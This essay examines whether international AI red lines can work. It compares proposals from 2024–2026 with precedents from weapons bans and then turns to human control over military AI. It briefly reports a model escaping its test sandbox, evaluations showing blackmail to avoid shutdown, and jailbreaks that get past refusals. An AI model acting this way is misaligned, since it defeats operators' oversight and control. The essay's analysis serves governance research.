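# Whether AI "red lines" can be drawn in practice: arms control precedents and the definition of dangerous capabilities

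## What a red line is, and what has been proposed for AI

An AI red line is a limit that nobody may cross, either on what people may do with AI or on what AI systems may do or be able to do. States or companies agree in advance on the limit and on the strong response that should follow if anyone crosses it. Diplomats have long used the phrase for an act that a government says it will not tolerate. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and some heads of government have applied it to the gravest risks they see in advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, large autonomous cyberattacks, and systems that escape their operators' control. The precedents that campaigners cite include the treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

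A working red line needs a boundary, a way to tell that someone has crossed it, and a response. The boundary has to be exact enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on which side of it a case falls. A text that only names a danger is a statement of concern, not a red line. Ordinary regulation usually allows an activity on conditions, such as a licence or a safety test, and lets the regulator weigh harm against benefit. A red line does not allow that weighing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the think tank The Future Society, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances".

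*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website in support of the campaign, argues that developers should have to prove before release that a system will stay within the red line. A fine or a prosecution comes too late if the harm is irreversible. The essay also proposes sharpening a boundary by identifying what is plainly acceptable and what plainly is not, then working through cases to shrink the grey area between them. Its hard case is "power-seeking", since a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless job for its user has, in some sense, sought power. Self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable event.

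### Four things a line can run through

A line on uses restricts what people may do with an AI system, for example by forbidding anyone to delegate a nuclear launch decision to one. A line on behaviours concerns what the system does, such as copying itself to another computer without authorisation. A line on capabilities concerns what the system is able to do, whether or not it has ever done it. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen would cross such a line as soon as its training ended. A line on inputs limits what goes into making the system, mainly computing power. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Passing that threshold triggers duties for the developer but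 does not ban the model.

The choice among these determines who must comply and how early anyone can detect a breach. An authority enforcing a line on uses normally learns of a breach after the prohibited use has occurred. A line on capabilities lets a tester find a breach before anyone is hurt, but it also prohibits a model that has not yet caused harm.

Campaign texts often fail to distinguish behaviours from capabilities. The organisers of the Global Call sort their examples into uses and behaviours, but then define behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". A model that has learned how to make a nerve agent but refuses every request for the recipe would comply with a red line on behaviours and violate one on capabilities. The difference matters in practice because users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's refusals, so a model trained to refuse can still reveal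 what it knows.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

An early list, and one that later campaigners lean on, came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024 they issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with five lines:

- No system should be able to copy itself, or build a successor as able as itself, unless humans explicitly approve and help.
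- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it would or could cross the other four.

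Three of the five red lines concern what a system can do, one concerns actions it takes, and the one on weapons concerns how much it adds to other people's abilities. The other four depend on the deception line, because nobody can measure whether a system crosses them if it reliably fools its examiners.

The Beijing scientists also went further than most of their successors on detection and response. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. But they did not set precise boundaries for their red lines, which depend on words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached the systems of Hugging Face,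 a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Whether that crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on whether the losses were "serious", and the statement had created no body to decide.

Two months after Beijing, governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit. According to the OECD-hosted essay, twenty technology organisations signed the resulting Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 countries and the European Union backed a ministerial statement on identifying risk thresholds. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company sets its own threshold and, because of the words "unless adequately mitigated", can continue past it once it judges its safeguards good enough. This is closer to self-regulation with conditions than to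 a prohibition. Still, leading companies now have frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and some of these include a commitment to stop development. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by the Global Call's organisers, is to "halt further development" of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified matching safeguards and security controls.

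The Global Call itself followed on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign endorses no particular line. Its examples on the side of uses include:

- delegating nuclear launch authority to AI;
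- killing by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

The organisers list four examples under behaviours: the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication, and any system that its operators could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Critics dispute whether examples this general count as red lines.

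Under the organisers' timetable, by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states could launch talks on a treaty. The organisers never planned for a treaty to be in force by that deadline.

In the months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six risk domains came up independently every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The claim of independence deserves some caution, since the people convening the workshops were promoting red lines. One workshop was a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. Its record, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, has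 seven domains, including autonomous control of critical infrastructure and a heading for human rights and justice, neither of which is among the six. The organisers write that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus".

Even when people agree on a domain for a red line, they can struggle to define the line itself, as one exchange in London shows. Participants discussed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in real time. Others pointed out that developers already use AI to train and improve AI, and that the process is continuous, so any cut-off would look arbitrary and provoke disputes. The group working on manipulation had similar trouble defining "material" manipulation and proving that an AI system had caused a given psychological harm.

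### The declarations of late 2026

Governments took up the subject seriously a year after the campaign began. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that the countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification and said he would write to the companies, as Euronews reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026). As a rough test, Türk said an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. This test infers a capability from a behaviour. By that test, AI had already crossed the line when he spoke because, as Stanciuc points out, the July escape was public and more than one laboratory had published evaluations showing blackmail-type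 behaviour.

Two weeks later, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Commentators liken the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

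The last request in the leaders' call resembles a red line, though the text does not use the term. A future institution would check whether AI had crossed capability thresholds, which nobody has written yet, and the response to a crossing would be a meeting. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), noted that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list. The call also does not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build most of the leading models. President Trump told the same General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, as El Cronista reported in *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections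 and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. The United States and China agreed that week on a bilateral channel for AI incidents, outside the leaders' initiative.

On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect responded with a narrower demand. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". In this process, AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The statement objects that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It proposes that governments turn those limits into one common threshold, with independent verification and an authority whose powers would also cover systems that companies use only internally. The statement comes closer to a red line than the autumn's other texts, but it gives no figure or test for the threshold, and the objection from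 London about continuous self-improvement fully applies to it.

The latest declaration is the Paris Call for AI security of 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video. They included leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the commitments from the Élysée's communiqué. Signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with attention to cyber and CBRN misuse and to loss of control, and to putting the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Developers also commit to having mechanisms for interrupting their systems, and governments to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm.

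Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain and Japan took part but are not on that list. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, as Libnanews (2026) reported, and the communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. The commitments could help detect when a red line has been crossed, but as the Élysée described them, they do not prohibit anything.

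Seven weeks before the Global Call's deadline, the year's diplomacy had produced no binding international red line. There is one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, but it sets out human rights obligations and is technology-neutral. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021.

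### What the law already forbids

Domestic and regional law has moved faster and taken a different approach. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans, among other things, subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, some biometric categorisation, and certain forms of real-time remote biometric identification. These are legally binding lines on uses. The Act forbids selling or using a system for these purposes, but it does not ban a general-purpose model just because it could serve them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations and can proceed once they meet them. According to the OECD-hosted essay, China requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content, which is closer to a line on behaviours.

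To see how common the European pattern is, Schwab and colleagues coded the AI provisions of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer, using data up to 30 July 2026. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions address uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, "so enforcement waits on harm". Only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings. International debate has settled on capability thresholds, but most of these jurisdictions have no equivalent in law.

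The study is a working paper, and one of its five authors works at The Future Society. It excludes the United States and China by design, and its count of provisions gives a minor guideline the same weight as a major statute. The mismatch may also be partly sensible. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument is the main one Schwab and colleagues dispute, holds that countries without a frontier developer can do little to constrain one and should instead govern how people deploy models. A state that cannot license OpenAI can still fine a hospital or a bank. But some harms depend on decisions that deployment rules don't cover. Schwab and colleagues observe that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A ban on use applies to the person who makes such an image, in whichever country that happens, but the developer who could have prevented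 it is usually in another country.

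## Which weapons prohibitions held, and what their lines had in common

Weapons treaties have a mixed record of keeping dangerous technologies out of use, though campaigners for AI red lines cite them as evidence that rivals can agree to do so. Armies fired millions of gas shells in the First World War despite a declaration against them. In the Second World War, most of the same powers had large stockpiles of gas but hardly used them in the fighting in Europe. Better treaty wording explains part of the difference. The rest depends on how useful the weapon was, whether the enemy could retaliate with it, and how much disgust it aroused.

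### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the best-known account of how enemies settle on limits. He began with people who have to coordinate without talking. Two people who must divide $100 can both settle on fifty-fifty, because each expects the other to expect it. Two commanders whose survival depends on choosing the same front line would probably choose a river. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. It has to stand out so plainly that each side knows the other has noticed it too, but it doesn't have to be fair or efficient.

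Enemies in wartime are in much the same position, since they can rarely negotiate and have little reason to believe each other. Schelling concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". Suppose one army decides to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Any of these limits might make sense, but the enemy sees only a gas attack. Its commanders have to guess which limit the attacker has in mind, whether he will keep to it, and whether he will recognise any limit on their reply. A rule of "no gas" removes this guesswork, and the first use shows both sides that the agreement is over.

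Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, excerpted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If a country may use ten nuclear weapons, he asked, why not eleven, or a hundred? Tacit bargaining leaves "little room for fine print".

A focal point can be arbitrary. The 38th parallel, which helped fix the stalemate in the Korean War, is only a line of latitude, but it was on everybody's map. A written convention can also be a focal point. Schelling thought that countries in the Second World War largely followed the Geneva rules on prisoners because the rules already existed and each side wanted its own prisoners treated well. Negotiators with time and lawyers can draw a line almost anywhere, but in a crisis each side has to judge the line from the other's conduct,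 and Schelling's argument about focal points applies again. He described what kind of terms to look for but made no claim about how often such agreements succeed.

### Two conditions for restraint

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) is by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Megan Lamberth, who used to work there. They looked for patterns in short histories of attempts to ban or limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia. A summary table lists each attempt's legal form, the kind of limit, the motive and whether it succeeded. They count an attempt as successful if states actually held back, with or without a treaty. They adapted the factors they use to explain success and failure from earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof.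 Because the cases illustrate the argument and Scharre and Lamberth judged success themselves, the table is better at suggesting causes than at testing them.

They argue that arms control needs to be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians, and its tendency to destabilise a crisis or upset the political order. States also have to want restraint from their rivals more than they want the weapon for themselves. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can obey it, whether they can tell if others are obeying it, and how many countries have to take part.

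Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can do what they do. On clarity, Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually fared better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Their table lists submarines, incendiary weapons and land mines under a 1980 agreement as cases of regulated use, and none is a clear success. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are an exception, since they worked for years despite very complicated rules. But they needed only two parties and limited what each side built or deployed in peacetime. Two of them, on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, collapsed after the Cold War, partly because one side or the other had begun to worry about missiles in third countries.

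Legal status made little difference to whether a prohibition held. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that treaties helped states coordinate, but that when one side violated the laws, the other almost always did too.

### Gas, from the Hague to the Second World War

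In 1899, the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* committed its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording did not cover gas released by other means or shells that had a second purpose. The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if an outside state joined the fighting. Britain acceded only in August 1907, according to correspondence published by the UK Foreign Office (1907).

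On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered, correctly, that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles.

The sequence of events doesn't suggest that a loophole caused the ban to fail. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, Germany had already fired 3,000 projectiles filled with an irritant at British troops in October 1914, and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions the following January. Neither attack had any effect. Within months of Ypres, the British had released chlorine of their own at Loos, and both sides were soon firing gas from artillery without pretending to obey the rules. Tighter wording would have deprived Germany of an excuse, but probably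 would not have kept gas off the battlefield. Nobody yet knew how useful gas would be, every army wanted a way out of the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would use it first.

The same Hague Peace Conference also adopted *Declaration (IV,1)*, which banned attacks from balloons for five years. The ban extended to "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include aeroplanes, which first flew four years later. States renewed the ban in 1907, but in the First World War all sides bombed each other's cities from the air.

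The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gaps in the gas declaration by prohibiting the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", however an army delivered them. Many states, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first.

All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began, but they hardly used them on Europe's battlefields beyond a few isolated incidents in Poland. In passages that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling argues that the Geneva Protocol only provided an agreement both sides could keep if they chose to, and that the threat of retaliation enforced it. The low military value of gas also helped, since commanders knew by 1939 that it would add to the suffering without deciding a battle. Even British planners preparing for a German invasion preferred explosives on the beaches and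 reserved gas for ports that the enemy had occupied.

Stigma alone did not protect people who could not retaliate with gas. Japan used small amounts of it against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers throughout the Holocaust.

The bombing of cities by the same governments in the same war gives some idea of how much the wording mattered. Britain and Germany both feared attacks on their civilians and at first tried to avoid them. But bombing military targets was lawful, many targets were in or near cities, and bombers were very inaccurate. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way at night hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side managed to restore the limit. Gas stayed in depots under central control, so a lost crew could not release it by accident, and nobody could have mistaken its use for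 a badly aimed lawful attack. The comparison isn't perfect, because air forces had built their plans around bombing and armies had not built theirs around gas. Still, it is good evidence that an all-or-nothing line survives mistakes better.

### Submarines and merchant ships

A rule can be clear and still be impossible to follow. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and provide for its crew's safety. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 expressly applied both duties to submarines. But a submarine that surfaced to warn a ship lost the concealment it depended on, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

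At the start of the First World War, German submarines mostly obeyed the rules against sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain armed merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and later to ram submarines on the surface. In February 1915, in retaliation for the British blockade, Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to partly restrain its submarines again, until it abandoned restraint altogether in January 1917. In 1939, Hitler ordered submarines to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war, but relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

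Reciprocity worked against restraint here. Each measure Britain took to protect its ships made it more dangerous for submarine crews to obey the rules, and each sinking without warning justified more such measures. The submarine was also too valuable to leave in port. A complete ban would have been a clearer line. Russia proposed one in 1899, when most delegates thought of submarines as coastal defences, and Britain proposed one in 1921–22, but by then France and others were unwilling. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a ban might have worked where regulation failed, but this is speculation, and their own emphasis on military value counts against it.

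### Expanding bullets and blinding lasers

Of the three new technologies that the 1899 conference restricted, only expanding bullets, which flatten on impact and tear a wider wound, stayed largely off the battlefield. According to *When is a bullet too deadly to use* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), smokeless powder had allowed bullets that seemed to leave cleaner, more treatable wounds by around the turn of the century. Britain then adopted the expanding "dum-dum" for campaigns in India and Sudan. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth argue in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* that the ban was largely the product of a "media spectacle" about the wounds. Stigma therefore came before the treaty and helped produce it.

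The parties agreed to give up "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", and the text adds examples, such as a bullet whose hard casing does not entirely cover the core. Anyone with a cartridge in hand can check for that. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of no proven violation in more than a century. (There is photographic evidence from Serbia in the First World War of explosive bullets used against people, according to Cornish, in *Expanding Bullets*, but a separate declaration covered those, and it is unclear whether anyone in authority approved.)

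Armies gave up little by complying with the ban on expanding bullets, because they had a permitted bullet that worked well enough. Low military value does not explain the ban's success very well, since police forces and hunters prefer expanding bullets, which stop the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. The ban was also narrower than its reputation suggests. The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* applied only to wars between its parties, and the legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, notes that many colonial powers took it to cover only wars among Europeans. The United States never joined, and its forces have used expanding bullets in hostage rescues and counterterrorism.

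Coupland and Loye point out that the declaration describes how a bullet is built, although its purpose was to prevent very large wounds, and that after a century of new ammunition, a bullet's construction is no longer a reliable guide to the wounds it causes. The earlier St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire such projectiles at equipment, but they have mostly kept to the original aim by avoiding bullets meant to explode inside a person.

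The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, defines the banned weapons by their purpose. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only use in combat or just "one of their combat functions". A state cannot escape the ban by giving the weapon a second use, as it could under the "sole object" wording of 1899. The protocol also sets no limit on the laser's power, which engineers might have made obsolete. But compliance depends on what the designers intended, which an outsider may find hard to establish, and the ban does not cover a laser built for another purpose that happens to blind someone.

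No army has fielded a blinding laser, although many have the technology to build one. The ban held because it came before armies had come to rely on these weapons, the injury struck people as especially cruel, and "dazzlers", which blind a person only temporarily, remained legal and serve many of the same purposes. Since no state had to give up anything important, the case shows that states can agree on a line in advance, but it is weak evidence of whether they would keep to it under pressure.

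### Anti-personnel mines

States have tried both regulating land mines and banning them. A 1980 protocol to the same convention allowed mines but generally required armies to keep them away from towns, or else mark or fence the minefields. Many ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. An international campaign of non-governmental organisations then pressed for a complete ban. The convention works by consensus, so the states in favour could not get a ban adopted there. They negotiated one in a separate process that began in Ottawa in 1996, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

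Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty undertake "never under any circumstances to use anti-personnel mines". The treaty defines these as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, even those fitted with devices that kill a person who tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth admire this arrangement because the rule is simple enough for the public to attach a stigma to, while the definition contains the exceptions that governments needed in order to sign.

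By 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed from their arsenals more than 53 million anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The stigma against these mines still had some effect outside the membership. In 2014 the United States pledged not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. But stigma did not restrain Russia, which has used at least seven types in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion.

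Many members may have given up weapons they did not expect to need, and that expectation changed once the threat of invasion returned. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Russia had never accepted the ban, so reciprocity gave them no reason to stay. The treaty's wording was as clear as it had been in 1997, but the weapon had become more valuable to states on Russia's border.

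### Did only the easy bans survive?

One objection is that people remember the bans that lasted, and that those bans lasted because the weapons were of little use. Trabucco writes for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Scharre and Lamberth largely concede the point about usefulness.

Their list includes many failures, so they are less open to the charge of counting only the bans that held. Two popes banned the crossbow, in 1097 and 1139, but European armies kept adopting it. Henry VIII restricted gun ownership in England in 1523 and reversed the policy twenty years later, when he went to war with France. The list still leaves out limits that nobody proposed because they seemed hopeless, so the true success rate is probably lower than the rate in the list.

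Some of the weapons that states gave up had military value. The mere threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Schelling gives the strongest example. The United States fought a large and costly war in Korea without using nuclear weapons, the most powerful it had, and he thought this set the precedent for later restraint. But when states have left a valuable weapon unused, it was usually because they feared retaliation or a wider war, or because a permitted alternative would do.

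A narrower version of the objection still holds. A line is most likely to fail when states believe that a weapon might be decisive, do not yet know whether it is, and fear that a rival will find out first. This was true of gas in 1915. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armed forces may be similarly reluctant to prohibit any use of AI because they see it as "game-changing".

### A checklist for a proposed line

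"No AI" would not work as a red line. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", and people do not even agree on what counts as AI. For any narrower proposal, the cases above suggest some questions that a drafter should be able to answer:

- **Is the forbidden thing different in kind from what stays legal?** A ban on all unauthorised self-copying passes this test. The Beijing scientists' line against "unduly" increasing power does not.
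- **Can someone get the same result by a route the text leaves open?** Germany did so with cylinders. A line that applied only to models on public release would leave out those that companies use internally.
- **Can the parties obey under pressure, and can they avoid crossing the line by accident?** Submarine crews could not do the first, and bomber crews could not do the second. A line on behaviours is especially exposed, because an AI system may cross it without anyone's order.
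- **What do the parties give up, and what may they still do instead?** Ordinary bullets and dazzlers made two of the bans cheap to keep.
- **Would others notice a crossing?** A gas attack was obvious to the soldiers under it. Software is harder, since a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one.
- **What would a violator expect to lose?** Where the other side could not retaliate, even the stigma against gas failed.
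- **Which countries or companies does the line depend on, and have they accepted it?** The mine ban lost members where the most threatening neighbour was outside it.
- **Will the wording still serve its purpose when the technology changes?** A technical description is easier to check, as with bullets, while a description of purpose lasts longer but leaves more room for argument about intent.

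## Drawing the line at a military use

The easiest AI red line to draw appears to be a rule that a person, never a machine, decides whether to use a weapon. It restricts a use, so nobody has to measure what a model can do. It also passes Schelling's test, because a human decision differs in kind from a machine's. Governments have discussed such a rule for nuclear weapons, for military operations in general and for weapons that choose their own targets. They agree fairly easily that humans should keep control, but they haven't agreed on what control means.

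### Nuclear launch

After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary included a similar statement. The two leaders also called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, which commits them to nothing specific.

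The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the last step in a long process. Before a president decides, sensors have to report an attack, officers have to judge whether the report is real, planners have to match weapons to targets, and advisers have to recommend a response. An AI system could interpret the radar data, draw up the target list and rank the options, and a president with a few minutes to decide might approve the top one, but a human would still have made the decision. It is also unclear whether a leader keeps "human control" by ordering in advance that missiles launch automatically if an enemy destroys the capital.

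No outsider can check whether either country complies. Satellites can count missile silos, but software and standing orders determine whether a human makes the decision, and nuclear powers guard both closely. A government that opened its command system to inspectors would risk showing an enemy how to disable it. Without inspections, the first clear evidence of a breach might be a launch. The leaders announced no checks, and Asia Financial noted that it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks. Official talks between the two countries on nuclear arms had already stalled.

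The commitment may hold anyway, because leaders already have reason not to give this decision to a machine that could start a war by mistake. As with the ban on expanding bullets, the parties give up little. A government would give up more if it expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could respond, since an automatic launch might then look like the only dependable way to retaliate.

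### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Nobody has published a text, so the understanding is known mainly from his interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes the interview at length.

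Bessent described the agreement inconsistently. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement covers every military decision, down to a single shot, while the last covers only the start of a large operation. A general who orders an offensive satisfies the last one even if machines then choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024.

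TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Bessent did not make clear whether they had agreed on a written mechanism, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but that the White House did not answer the Epoch Times' request for details.

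On the narrow reading, the understanding rules out a war that a machine starts by itself. That is worth ruling out, but neither country is known to want it. This reading would not obstruct the Autonomous Warfare Command that US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September. The broad reading would forbid weapons that navies have relied on for decades.

### What "meaningful human control" could mean

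Diplomats and campaigners have argued for years over how much human involvement is enough when lethal autonomous weapons are used, usually under the heading of "meaningful human control". These weapons, which need not use AI, select and engage targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and it then attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a preset description. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

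People disagree about what counts as selecting a target. Suppose an officer sends out a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain type in a valley. The officer has chosen the type of tank, and the weapon picks the individual tanks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input", which would include this weapon. A government that wanted to keep it could argue that the officer selected the targets when he approved the target description.

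Software that only recommends targets raises the opposite difficulty. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used systems called Lavender and The Gospel to generate lists of people and sites to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly separates these from autonomous weapons, because a human still decides on the strike. But it warns that operators may start approving the software's suggestions automatically.

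The pace of modern targeting makes this more likely. The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"*, a Romanian account based on The Guardian's reporting. One reviewer working around the clock would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Many teams share the work, and the figure does not show how many of the targets came from AI. Still, a rule that requires approval would change little unless it also required that reviewers have the time and information to judge.

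Timing is just as hard to settle. Some time always passes between a human decision and its effect, a fraction of a second for a rifle and much longer for a cruise missile. The delay matters more when more can change during it. A weapon that searches a small patch of empty sea for ten minutes will probably find only what its operator expected. If it searches a town for six hours, a school bus may arrive after the last human decision. A treaty could set a maximum time, but that would be a limit of degree, so Schelling's objection would apply.

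Two kinds of existing weapon show why the definition matters. Many warships carry defensive guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles on their own once the crew has switched them to automatic. A human approving each shot would often be too slow. Loitering munitions are small aircraft that circle an area and then dive onto a target. With some types, an operator picks the target from a video feed. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, search for radar signals and attack the source without an operator approving the target.

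A rule that a person must approve each target would be clear, but it would outlaw the defensive guns along with the Harpy. Governments won't accept that, so any workable rule has to allow some autonomous weapons and ban others.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and would restrict the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. Its suggested restrictions include limits on a weapon's types of target, duration of operation and area of operation, and a requirement that someone can supervise it and switch it off.

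The table applies three possible rules to the weapons above. The last column uses the Shenzhen understanding, read narrowly to mean that a human must be involved in launching a major operation.

| Weapon | A person approves each target | Red Cross proposal | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
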